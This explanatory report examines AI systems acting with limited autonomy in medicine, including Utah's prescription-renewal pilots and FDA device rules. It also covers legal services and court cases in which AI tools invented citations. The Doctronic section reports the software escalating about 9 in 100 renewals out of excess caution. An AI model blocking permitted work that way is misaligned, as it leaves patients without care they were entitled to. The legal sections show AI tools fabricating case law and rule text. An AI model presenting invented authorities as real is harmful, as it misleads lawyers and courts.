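In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, later renamed LumineticsCore, software that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images. Staff in a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software gives one of two results. Either it has detected more than mild disease and the patient should see an eye specialist, or it has not and the patient should return in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to read, it gives no diagnosis.

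The authorisation covered adults with diabetes who had not previously been diagnosed with the eye disease. It excluded people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters, people who had already had certain eye treatments, and pregnant women.

In the trial behind the authorisation, the software analysed 819 patients. It detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. About 27% of its positive results were false alarms, which an eye specialist could correct. About 4% of its negative results were wrong, and those patients would have no further check until the next year's test. That delay is tolerable partly because the disease usually develops slowly and people with symptoms are not eligible.

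The software has a lot of autonomy but no creativity. It can misread an image, but it cannot make up a diagnosis or recommend a drug, because it has no way to express either. Such a test can also improve access. In a small randomised trial by Wolf and colleagues (2024), all the young people with diabetes who were offered the AI test at their clinic completed an eye exam, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist.

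### Utah's renewal pilots

Doctronic's software makes a wider range of decisions and gets most of its information from a conversation. Utah normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office and a profession's regulator can jointly relax a state rule for one product for a limited time. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, lets the software renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not start a drug or change a treatment plan.

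A renewal works as follows:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. The software reads the label and checks Surescripts, a national prescription database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it sends the case to a doctor.
3. The chatbot asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests that are due.
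4. The software compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either renews the prescription or escalates the case.

A patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI system produced the renewal and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

The agreement sets three phases of review. For the first 250 patients, doctors approve every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after the software has sent it. After that, they check 5–10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample, which would be much weaker than the signed terms.

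The state has since tightened the first phase. A group of drugs can now move to the second phase only after 250 renewals within that group, and only with the office's approval. Under the original rule, 250 renewals of allergy tablets and antacids could have qualified blood thinners for the second phase. The new rule's effect still depends on how the state groups the drugs. Doctronic's drug list has a class for drugs that prevent clots, which includes aspirin as well as apixaban and rivaroxaban. If the groups follow these classes, renewals of aspirin could count towards the 250 that apixaban needs.

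The state's account of the excluded drugs is also hard to follow. In a May 2026 memo, the Utah Department of Commerce said the list leaves out drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. In the same memo, it proposed that patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel have current laboratory results on file, and that patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. The proposals seem sensible, but they suggest the original list was less cautious than the state claimed.

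### Doctronic's first five months

In May 2026 Utah published results from the pilot's first five months, when every renewal needed a doctor's approval. Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report the results as percentages, which the table converts into cases per 100 requests.

| AI's decision | Physicians' judgement | Cases per 100 |
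|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 66 |
| Renew | First wanted more information, second agreed with the AI | 4 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 2 |
| Escalate | Escalation was appropriate | 19 |
| Escalate | Escalation was overly cautious | 9 |

The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests. At least one of two physicians agreed with 97% of those recommendations. The first physician agreed with 91% and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. Those renewals would not necessarily have caused harm, but if the software had issued 1,000 renewals by itself at the same rate, about 90 would have gone to a pharmacy before a doctor could ask for more information.

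The 97% figure is lenient because a second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned. If each physician independently has a 60% chance of noticing that a renewal is unsafe, both will notice only 36% of the time, so an unsafe renewal has a 64% chance of counting as appropriate. A fairer check would also give a second physician a random sample of the renewals that the first approved.

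Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the licensing board, that reviewing doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. Perfect agreement is therefore an unreasonable standard, since two careful doctors may differ on whether a blood test is recent enough. However, agreement cannot reveal a mistake that the AI and the doctors share. The doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they too would miss an ulcer the patient had not mentioned.

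The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, which may have inclined them to trust the product even if they were honest. Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small. If the data had covered 200 requests, the 91% would be based on 144 recommendations, and the true rate could be from about 86% to 95%. The state has begun an independent evaluation.

In January 2026 a state spokesperson told Axios that, according to Doctronic's data, the AI's prescription recommendations matched those of doctors in more than 99% of cases. The figure probably comes from a company study that Doctronic cited in its application. In the study's 500 urgent-care consultations, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time and its leading diagnosis matched 81% of the time. Treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether to renew a long-term drug, so the study was weak evidence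 of how well the AI would perform in the pilot.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor-to-moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, though the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. Doctors had approved every renewal, so the safety record does not show how the software would perform alone. The office also had no robust evidence of benefits, because it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

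Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz has said the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Approving every renewal that was escalated out of excess caution would raise the AI's share of approvals from 72% to about 81%. But the software does not distinguish unnecessary escalations from necessary ones, so loosening its rules may also let it approve some of the 19 cases per 100 that needed a doctor. The state office seems to understand this risk, since it called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" and wrote that "we aren't rushing" to reduce it.

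### Legion's agreement thresholds

Doctronic's agreement requires the company to measure how often physicians agree with the AI but sets no minimum rate. Utah set more specific limits for Legion Health, a psychiatry clinic whose software renews maintenance drugs such as common antidepressants. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy excludes controlled substances, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) and antipsychotics from the clinic's pilot, and the software cannot start a drug or change a dose.

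The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care* describes the process from the patient's side. The patient verifies their identity and prescription and answers a few questions about how they are doing. The case goes to a clinician immediately if the patient requests it or shows signs of suicidality, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

A physician must approve each of the first 250 requests before it goes to the pharmacy, and physicians' agreement with the AI must exceed 98%. Physicians review the next 1,000 requests after these go to the pharmacy, and agreement must exceed 99%. The company then moves to monthly random samples.

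A 98% threshold allows four disagreements in 250 cases. With exactly four, the 95% upper bound on the long-run disagreement rate is about 3.6%. A system that physicians would disagree with 3% of the time has about a 13% chance of passing. The second stage is stricter, allowing nine disagreements in 1,000, which gives an upper bound of about 1.6%. A system with a 2% disagreement rate would almost never pass. But the software is already sending prescriptions by then, so patients bear the risk while this better evidence is collected.

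Neither of Doctronic's reported rates, 91% and 97%, would have met Legion's first threshold. The comparison is rough because Legion's drug list is narrower and its patients are stable. Still, Doctronic's pilot oddly has no published minimum even though its list includes blood thinners, while Legion's pilot, which renews antidepressants, has two.

Careless reviewers make these thresholds easier to meet. If physicians notice 60% of the faulty renewals, nine disagreements in 1,000 would suggest about 15 faults, so a system that passed at 99.1% would be right in about 98.5% of cases. The state could plant errors to measure how many its reviewers catch, as the invented clinic does. It could also count dangerous misses separately, because an overlooked case of mania and a dispute over a blood test lower the agreement rate by the same amount.

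### The licensing board's objections

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the Doctronic pilot's immediate suspension. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every refill requires a doctor to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary, and check for side effects and new interactions. Patients who keep refilling a drug without this review may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

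The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Officials said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was approving every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". They promised to share data with the board and involve it in future proposals. They also reminded board members that their role was advisory and that they should have agreed on such a letter in a public meeting.

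The first phase may well be as safe as ordinary care, but the board's objection applies mainly to phases in which no doctor reads the case beforehand. In July, the company expected to fully automate refills soon, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

The state made its better argument in its May memo. In many clinics, a covering doctor works through a queue of refill requests and gives each one little individual review. Utah pharmacists may already dispense an emergency refill of some drugs without the prescriber's authorisation. The board was describing how doctors ought to renew prescriptions, and they may usually be less careful than that. But the state also concedes in the memo that these comparisons are imperfect. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Doctronic's pilot covers long-term illness, where recent test results matter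 most.

Neither side has measured how often ordinary renewals are wrong. Researchers could settle the question by sending a random half of eligible requests through the usual clinic queue and comparing harmful errors, delays and missed doses in the two groups. The state's reports so far don't include this comparison.

Access to the patient's health record or a free video visit could give the software better information. The memo considered whether Utah should require these, recommend them, or change nothing, and chose to recommend them and have Doctronic record why patients decline. A requirement might exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since by one estimate 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. But a missing record is most dangerous for patients whose health has changed, and some of them will decline.

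The state proposed stricter safeguards for blood thinners. Before each refill, the software would ask about bleeding, symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, new painkillers that raise the risk, and planned procedures. Any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. The first fill would last 30 days, and the patient would see a doctor at about day 90 and twice a year after that. The visits and laboratory results matter because the questions would miss a patient whose ulcer has no symptoms. The office's published list of contract changes includes the new rule for drug groups and the removal of butalbital, used for headaches, and flecainide, used for irregular heartbeats, but not the blood-thinner safeguards.

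Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, raised further objections in JAMA Health Forum in March 2026. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, the system launched with little evidence of its performance and no plan for independent evaluation. Doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for a check-up, and automatic renewal could end that. TechTarget reports that she also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted system with less scrutiny than the original received.

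The state has addressed some of these concerns by starting an outside evaluation, publishing some results, and including Mello in its advisory group. Her warning about changes to the product still applies. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs to its list, and a looser escalation rule could change the system's risk as much as a new drug would.

Mello also questioned who would be accountable for errors. Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The state proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The state now says companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must have insurance or funds to cover it.

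Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, but under the signed agreement, the licensing division will not take action against a Doctronic provider merely for being the named prescriber, as long as the provider does not deal directly with the patient or with another provider. Patients can still sue, but the named prescriber may face no professional discipline for failing to read the prescription. That is hard to reconcile with the office's claim that licensing standards remain "untouched" for the responsible professionals.

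### The expansion of October 2026

On 5 October 2026, Utah announced three more pilots and agreements with its two largest health systems. August AI will renew existing prescriptions from a list of about 148 drugs, beginning with lower-risk ones, according to FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Expect Fitness will use AI to plan pelvic-floor exercises for women. Its software assigns diagnosis codes from a questionnaire and drafts a home exercise plan, which physical therapists will review at first, according to Holland & Knight. HealthDay reports that both companies need written approval before they reduce human oversight.

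Nolla's acne pilot goes further because its software evaluates a new problem and starts a treatment. It may not treat people who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. According to the state, two independent physicians approve each prescription in the first stage, which makes it stricter than Doctronic's first stage. A physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews, which partly addresses the objection to company reviewers.

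| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted action | Renew about 190 drugs | Renew psychiatric maintenance drugs | Diagnose acne and start one of eight skin treatments |
| Doctors approve beforehand | 250 renewals in each drug group | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Doctors review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
| Later monthly check | 5–10% | Random sample | At least 10% |
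| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the signed agreement | Above 98%, then above 99% | At least 95%, with no missed exclusion |

Nolla's threshold is the loosest of the published figures. Five disagreements among 100 patients would meet it, and the true disagreement rate could then be as high as about 10%. That rate is acceptable if the disagreements are about which cream to use. The separate rule that the software must not miss any exclusions matters more because it covers patients who are pregnant or need a different kind of care. After a severe adverse event, the company must notify the state within 24 hours and return to full review by physicians.

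The office says it is less willing to test a use when the possible harm is greater and harder to undo. The acne pilot and August AI's plan to begin with lower-risk drugs follow this principle. Doctronic's original list fits it less well because it included two blood thinners and a drug for irregular heartbeats.

The agreements with Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health set common terms on matters such as privacy and governance, but they do not give any system new authority. The state must still approve each pilot that a hospital department proposes. At the announcement, which KPCW covered, Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain said that up to 40% of current providers may have retired by 2035 and that AI could help fill the gap. Jim Hotaling, a surgeon at the university, described a tool that only gave advice. It found a note in a long record that three of a patient's male relatives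 had died young of sudden cardiac death. Hotaling confirmed this with the patient, who then received treatment for a dangerous heart rhythm.

By October, Utah had approved software that starts treatment, but had limited it to skin creams and required doctors' approval at first. Doctronic was still in its first phase seven months after its launch. Its initial 12-month term ran to October 2026, and the office has said that extending it requires a new decision.

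### When software is a medical device

US states regulate who may practise medicine, while the FDA regulates medical devices. Software generally counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts software that supports a health professional if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or similar patterns, such as a heart tracing.
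- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
- It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The mammography software and the eye test fail the first condition because they analyse images. A tool like Penda's might qualify for the US exemption if it showed clinicians the reasons for its warnings.

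The FDA relaxed its interpretation in January 2026, when it revised its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*. It had expected exempt software to offer more than one option. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. At about the same time, FDA commissioner Marty Makary said the agency did not plan to police products that simply provide information, as ChatGPT or Google does.

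Neither change clearly covers a chatbot that renews prescriptions. While a doctor approves every renewal, Doctronic could argue that its software only makes recommendations to a professional, who can check the patient's answers and the guideline. Once the software sends renewals directly to the pharmacy, no professional sees the recommendation before it takes effect, so the exemption no longer fits. The software also does more than provide information. It could therefore become subject to the device rules when it moves from one phase to the next, even if the model stays the same.

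Software that loses the exemption is regulated as a device only if it also meets the definition of one. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and they would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Utah's descriptions support both sides. The state has called renewals administrative work, but the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) described a system that would "legally participate in medical decision-making".

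Utah cannot waive federal law, and the office says its pilots do not interfere with the FDA's authority. The agreement makes Doctronic responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs, but leaves open whether it needs any. If the FDA treated the software as a device, it could ask for evidence of safety and effectiveness that the state's agreement thresholds do not provide.

In its presentation to the licensing board, the state suggested that the FDA evaluate an AI system's training, that the state monitor the system through a "digital residency", and that the licensing division supervise it afterward. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has also argued for licensing AI under common standards. A residency would be useful only if it tested how the system responds when a patient leaves out an important fact, because doctors in training learn to look for such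 omissions.

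## Restricted legal services and court records of AI errors

Few trials of legal AI follow clients to an outcome, so most of the evidence comes from services that act within narrow limits and from court judgments about lawyers who filed something false. The services report how many cases they handle or how fast, whereas Utah publishes how often physicians agree with the AI. The judgments don't show how common mistakes are, but some explain in unusual detail how a mistake reached the court.

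### Small debts in England

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield.Law, the first law firm in England and Wales to provide its services purely through AI. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reports that the firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. The client uploads invoices and contracts, and the software writes a letter demanding payment, prepares the claim, handles correspondence and guides the client up to trial.

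The SRA described these safeguards when it announced the decision:

- The software takes a step only if the client has approved it.
- It cannot propose case law, which the regulator considers a high-risk area for language models.
- The firm watches claims more closely during the launch phase.
- Named solicitors answer for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

This is level A2 on Liu and Liu's scale, except that the client, not a professional, approves each step. A small business owner knows whether an invoice is right and whether the customer complained about the work, so she may catch factual errors that a solicitor would miss. She is less likely to notice that the claim includes too much interest. The monitoring solicitors have to catch legal errors like this, and the SRA did not state in its announcement what share of claims those solicitors read.

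The ban on case law prevents the best-known type of AI error in court, and probably does Garfield's clients little harm because many small debt claims depend on facts. Slaughter and May, a London law firm, described Garfield's first reported trial win, in July 2026. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human resources consultant, recovered £7,000 in unpaid fees. Garfield prepared the claim, the response to a counterclaim, four witness statements and the trial bundle, but a barrister argued the case. The dispute was about whether an oral agreement existed and what its terms were, so the result probably depended on the witnesses as well as the paperwork. Counterclaims also mean that a £10,000 limit on claims does not fully cap a client's loss, since a client who loses one may owe money as well as going unpaid.

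According to Garfield's own figures, clients started more than 600 claims in just over a year, and the firm recovered or resolved more than £500,000. That is about £830 per claim started, but the figures leave out how much the clients were owed, how many claims are still open, and how many debtors would have paid after any formal letter, so they don't give a success rate. Garfield's founder, Philip Young, argues that small businesses often gave up on debts because pursuing them cost too much. If he is right, the fair comparison for many clients is with recovering nothing. A study could test this by following similar businesses that used a solicitor, filled in the court forms themselves or gave up.

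The SRA authorised a second AI firm, LawFairy, in February 2026. LawFairy analyses visa eligibility, sponsorship and routes to citizenship (Thomas, 2026, *Future of law*). A client given a wrong answer about a visa could lose the right to live in the country, and capping the value of claims cannot limit that harm.

### The AI arbitrator

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to accept an arbitrator's decision. AAA-ICDR (2025), the American Arbitration Association together with its international division, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It handles construction disputes between two parties that an arbitrator can decide on documents alone. AAA-ICDR's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* sets out the procedure:

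1. The parties submit their claims and evidence.
2. The software summarises each side's submissions, and the parties confirm that the summaries are accurate.
3. The software analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award that cites the record.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it as needed, and issues the award.

Both parties must opt in, or the case goes to ordinary arbitration. Troutman Pepper Locke, a law firm, calls the service "a supervised workflow" and not a robot judge. Aceris Law, an arbitration firm, describes the disputes as low-value and reports that developers trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards. The published conditions restrict the type of case, but accounts of the service do not give a dollar limit.

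Approval before action matters here because US courts rarely overturn an arbitration award for an ordinary mistake of fact or law. The second step is probably the best safeguard, since each party knows its own file and has good reason to object if the summary leaves out an important invoice. The arbitrator's review is harder to assess. Radiologists and physicians in the earlier experiments often accepted wrong suggestions shown beside the evidence, and a complete draft award may have the same effect. The association could ask arbitrators to record a provisional result before they open the draft, and then publish how often the signed award differs from that result.

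The results so far are projections. Akin's *International Arbitration* reports that AAA-ICDR expects an award in 30 to 45 days, instead of the usual 60 to 75 for a low-value case decided on documents. An AAA-ICDR promotional sheet also advertises cost savings. Neither source measures whether the awards are right, and parties who agree to use the service may have simpler disputes than those who refuse.

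### Sampling in document review

Software has long had more autonomy in reviewing documents before trial. Each side must usually hand over the relevant documents it holds, which in a large case means searching hundreds of thousands of emails. The software labels each document relevant or irrelevant, and nobody reads most of the rejected ones. US courts have accepted such methods since *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* in 2012, and English courts since *Pyrrho Investments v. MWB Property* in 2016.

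Lawyers check the result by reading a random sample of the rejected documents. Suppose the software sorts 500,000 documents and marks 60,000 as relevant. Lawyers read those and find that 48,000 really are. They then read 1,500 of the 440,000 rejected documents and find 15 relevant ones, or 1%. The estimate is therefore that the software missed 1% of 440,000, or 4,400 documents. Recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search found, is

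48,000 / (48,000 + 4,400) ≈ 92%.

Fifteen is a small number, so the estimate is rough. The 95% confidence interval for the share missed is about 0.56% to 1.64%, or between 2,500 and 7,200 missed documents, which puts recall between about 87% and 95%. The estimate also depends on the lawyers recognising every relevant document in the sample. If they notice only three in four, the software probably missed nearly 5,900 documents.

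Recall can be poor even when only a small share of the rejected documents are relevant. If the search had found only 1,000 relevant documents and 0.5% of the other 499,000 were relevant, it would have missed about 2,500 and found less than 30% of the total. A vendor could still truthfully say that 99.5% of the rejected documents were irrelevant.

Sampling also treats all documents as equally important. If ten of the rejected emails would decide the case, a sample of 1,500 has about a 3% chance of containing any of them. Lawyers therefore also need targeted searches, such as a search of everything the main witnesses wrote in the week before the contract was signed.

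Courts accept this for documents partly because reading everything is too expensive in the largest cases, and partly because the older methods were poor. In 1985 David Blair and M. E. Maron tested a keyword search on about 40,000 documents from a lawsuit. The lawyers thought they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but had found about 20%. The opposing side can also challenge the method or ask for particular documents that seem to be missing.

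### From prompt to sanction

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline in New York over an injury from a serving cart. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to find precedents against the airline's motion to dismiss the claim. The filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist.

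Several checks failed. Schwartz did not read the decisions in a legal database, and when he doubted one, he asked ChatGPT whether it was real. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without reading them either. The first check that worked was by the airline's lawyers, who looked for the cases and told the court they could not find them. Schwartz and LoDuca could still have withdrawn the citations, but they submitted copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, largely because they had stood by the false cases. He also required them to write to the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions.

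The English case *Ayinde v. Haringey* began with a homeless man's claim against a London council. His barrister, Sarah Forey, cited five cases that did not exist, and the law centre that instructed her did not catch them. When the council's lawyers asked for copies, the law centre dismissed the problem as cosmetic errors instead of looking for the cases. A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each. In June 2025 a higher court referred the lawyers involved to their regulators. It also found grounds to consider contempt proceedings against Forey but decided not to start them.

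Nobody traced the false citations in *Ayinde* to a prompt. Forey denied using AI to write the document, and the court concluded that she had either used it despite her denial or deliberately included false cases. The failures that followed resemble those in *Mata*, and the opponent's lawyers were again the first to notice the false citations.

A later English case left a complete record. In March 2026 Pinsent Masons, a large international law firm, asked a court to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases because he was moving to another firm. Such applications are usually uncontested, and judges decide them without a hearing. The draft order would also have released him from liability as a liquidator, and the judge asked what power the court had to do that. A junior solicitor, called Lawyer A in the judgment, asked an AI tool that the firm was piloting. Judge Mullen (2026), in *Anthony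 Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, reconstructed what happened from 59 pages of chat records.

| Stage | What happened | Check that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Research, 20 March | The tool invented the text of a rule and advised Lawyer A to verify it on the government's legislation website | Lawyer A apparently did not open the rule |
| Report to a senior colleague | Lawyer A emailed the text without mentioning AI | Samantha Poulton had once looked for such a power without success, but assumed Lawyer A had found it |
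| Approval, 30 March | Steven Cottee, the partner, replied that the letter looked "good to go" | He did not look up the rule, and Poulton gave the letter only a cursory review because he had approved it |
| Last minutes before sending | The tool could not retrieve the rule and again recommended checking it | Lawyer A removed the quotation marks but still presented the words as the rule's text |
| Receipt by the court | The judge looked up the rule and found that the words did not exist | None; this check worked |
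| Explanation, 14 April | The tool helped write a second letter, which called the text a summary of several rules | Poulton checked the rules it cited but did not establish how Lawyer A had produced the text |

Two experienced lawyers approved the junior lawyer's work before the firm acted on it. The second approval added much less protection than an independent check would have, because Poulton relied on Cottee's approval, and Cottee relied on a quotation that looked copied from the statute. If each had independently had a 70% chance of catching the false rule, both would have missed it only 9% of the time.

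The tool's warnings reached only Lawyer A. A firm could make such warnings harder to ignore by requiring a link to the official text beside every quotation in a draft, so that supervisors see at once which quotations lack one. This would also help when supervisors do not know that anyone used AI.

The direct harm was small. The clients obtained the substance of their order through new solicitors, and Pinsent Masons agreed to pay the extra costs and referred itself to the SRA. The judge publicly admonished the firm, Poulton and Cottee. He wrote that he might only have ensured that the firm covered its clients' costs if it had given the true reason and apologised once he pointed out that the quoted text did not exist.

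### Legal products and automated checking

The errors in the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026) came from a specialist tool. Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer, was appealing his client's prison sentence. A member of his staff uploaded court documents to CoCounsel, the AI platform within the Westlaw legal database, to produce a first draft. Howe spent six hours adding to the draft, then filed the brief with the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results".

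All the authorities were real, but three quotations were false. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a longer sentence in an earlier case, *United States v. Washington*, when it had upheld one. Howe worked on the draft for hours without checking these passages against the decisions. The prosecution had an opportunity to object, but according to the opinion, the court found the errors through its own review.

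The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, removed Howe from the appeal, refused to pay him for it and referred him for possible discipline. His client had to wait for a new lawyer and new briefs, and measuring the harm only by the lawyer's penalty leaves out that delay.

National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes another example, the trademark dispute *Flycatcher v. Affable*, in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. After he filed more false citations, the judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a decision on the merits. In October 2026 she also ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. Repeated AI reviews with similar weaknesses can all miss the same false case, but one search in a legal database would probably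 have found it.

In *Mata*, *Cork*, *Farris* and *Flycatcher*, a lawyer asked software for text and then submitted it. The software had no authority to file anything, so these cases are poor evidence that agents are more dangerous than assistants. They do not show that agents are safe either, because an agent with permission to file would have removed the lawyer's last chance to check the text.

### What the court database counts

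Charlotin lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. He excludes the wider set of false citations that no court has discussed, as well as mere allegations, with occasional exceptions for unconfirmed cases he judges to belong. MPR News (2025) reported that the list had 206 cases in July 2025. By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data.

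Counts of court cases involving AI errors depend on which cases are included. Charlotin's database had 59 UK cases in June 2026, according to Goodman in the Law Gazette. By September, a barrister's separate tracker had reached 76 (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*), but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

Vaquill AI analysed the US entries and attributed 885 to people who represented themselves and 587 to lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. About 80% of the lawyer entries do not name the AI tool. Of the 117 that do, about 57 involve ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 involve products sold to lawyers. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, analysed lawyers' cases up to October 2025 and found that the plaintiff's lawyers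 were responsible in 56% and the defence in 31%.

A count like this depends on several unknown quantities. The number of recorded cases is roughly

N × p × s,

where N is the number of filings prepared with AI, p is the share that contain invented material, and s is the share of those that a court notices and writes about, in a decision that reaches the database. Suppose lawyers prepare 100,000 filings with AI, 2% contain something false, and courts record a tenth of those. The database gains 200 cases. It also gains 200 if lawyers prepare a million filings, 0.1% contain something false, and courts record a fifth. The error rate is twenty times higher in the first example, but the counts are identical.

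The Fifth Circuit (2026), another federal appeals court, cited the database in *Fletcher v. Experian* and wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better". This fairly describes the burden on courts. But the count may be rising because lawyers are using AI more or judges are looking harder, so it does not show that an AI-assisted brief is now more likely to contain a false citation. It also does not show that self-represented people make more mistakes per filing than lawyers, or that ChatGPT is worse than legal products. Each comparison requires the number of filings without errors.

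A better study would draw a random sample of filings from court records and check every citation, including those nobody challenged. Researchers would also need to know which filings involved AI. A court could ask filers to disclose this, though careless filers might be the least likely to answer honestly.

### Errors that pass a citation check

Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports that LawDistrict, a company that provides legal documents, analyzed 3,609 documented errors. Invented citations accounted for 53%, misdescribed real cases 26%, and false quotations 20%. Checking only whether a case exists would miss nearly half of these errors. The true share of subtler errors is probably higher, since invented cases are the easiest errors to find.

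Some errors involve no false citation. Cat Casey, a legal technology specialist quoted in TechNewsWorld's *Law Firms Grapple With Hallucinated Legal Logic, Shadow AI*, warns that an invented legal theory "passes every cite check". Pinsent Masons' second letter referred to real insolvency rules, which Poulton checked, but Lawyer A had not drawn the letter's false text from them. In the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers deleted invented cases but kept the statements of law that the cases had supposedly supported. The judge called this a cover-up, according to Vaquill AI. To catch such errors, a reviewer has to check what supports each proposition as well as whether each citation is correct.

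Alex Smith of iManage, a legal software company, told Goodman that opponents tend to expose false material in court, while an error in a contract may stay hidden until something goes wrong. For example, if a lease should require six months' notice but the draft allows three, the clause may look normal, and the parties may have relied on it for years by the time the error causes a problem. A contract can therefore need as much care as a brief.

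Even in court, opponents do not reliably catch AI errors. In June 2026, a federal judge in Mississippi disqualified lawyers on both sides of a fee dispute because both had submitted filings with AI-generated mistakes, according to an ABA Journal report reproduced by Currier. Opponents may also lack the money to check. In *Cork* there was no opposing argument, which Judge Mullen considered a particular reason for care.

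Judges have made similar errors. In 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out false quotations or other mistakes. They later explained that an intern had used ChatGPT for one order and a law clerk had used Perplexity for the other. In both courts, staff released a draft before the usual review, and a rule about AI research would not have fixed that part of the failure.

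A lawyer's false citation can also become part of a judgment. In the Georgia divorce case *Shahid v. Esaam*, a trial judge signed an order prepared by one side's lawyer that relied on cases that did not exist. An appeals court set the order aside in 2025. Judges often ask the winning side to draft an order, so they need to check these drafts even if their own staff never use AI.

### The minimum a lawyer must check

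Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association's ethics opinion on generative AI described earlier, makes the level of checking "depend on the GAI [generative AI] tool and the specific task", as quoted by Vaquill AI. For example, a lawyer using a tool to summarise many long contracts may not have to read them all if the lawyer has read a smaller set and found the tool's summaries of those accurate. For court filings, however, the opinion tells lawyers to review the AI's analysis and citations before submission, and to correct false statements, misleading arguments and failures to cite controlling authority.

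In England, *Ayinde* imposes a broader duty on lawyers who use AI for research. Dame Victoria Sharp, in a passage quoted by Mullen, held that they must check the research against authoritative sources before using it professionally, whether to advise a client or address a court. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on a colleague's AI research. She separately described AI as useful in managing large disclosure exercises, so the duty to verify research does not require anyone to read every document the software sorts.

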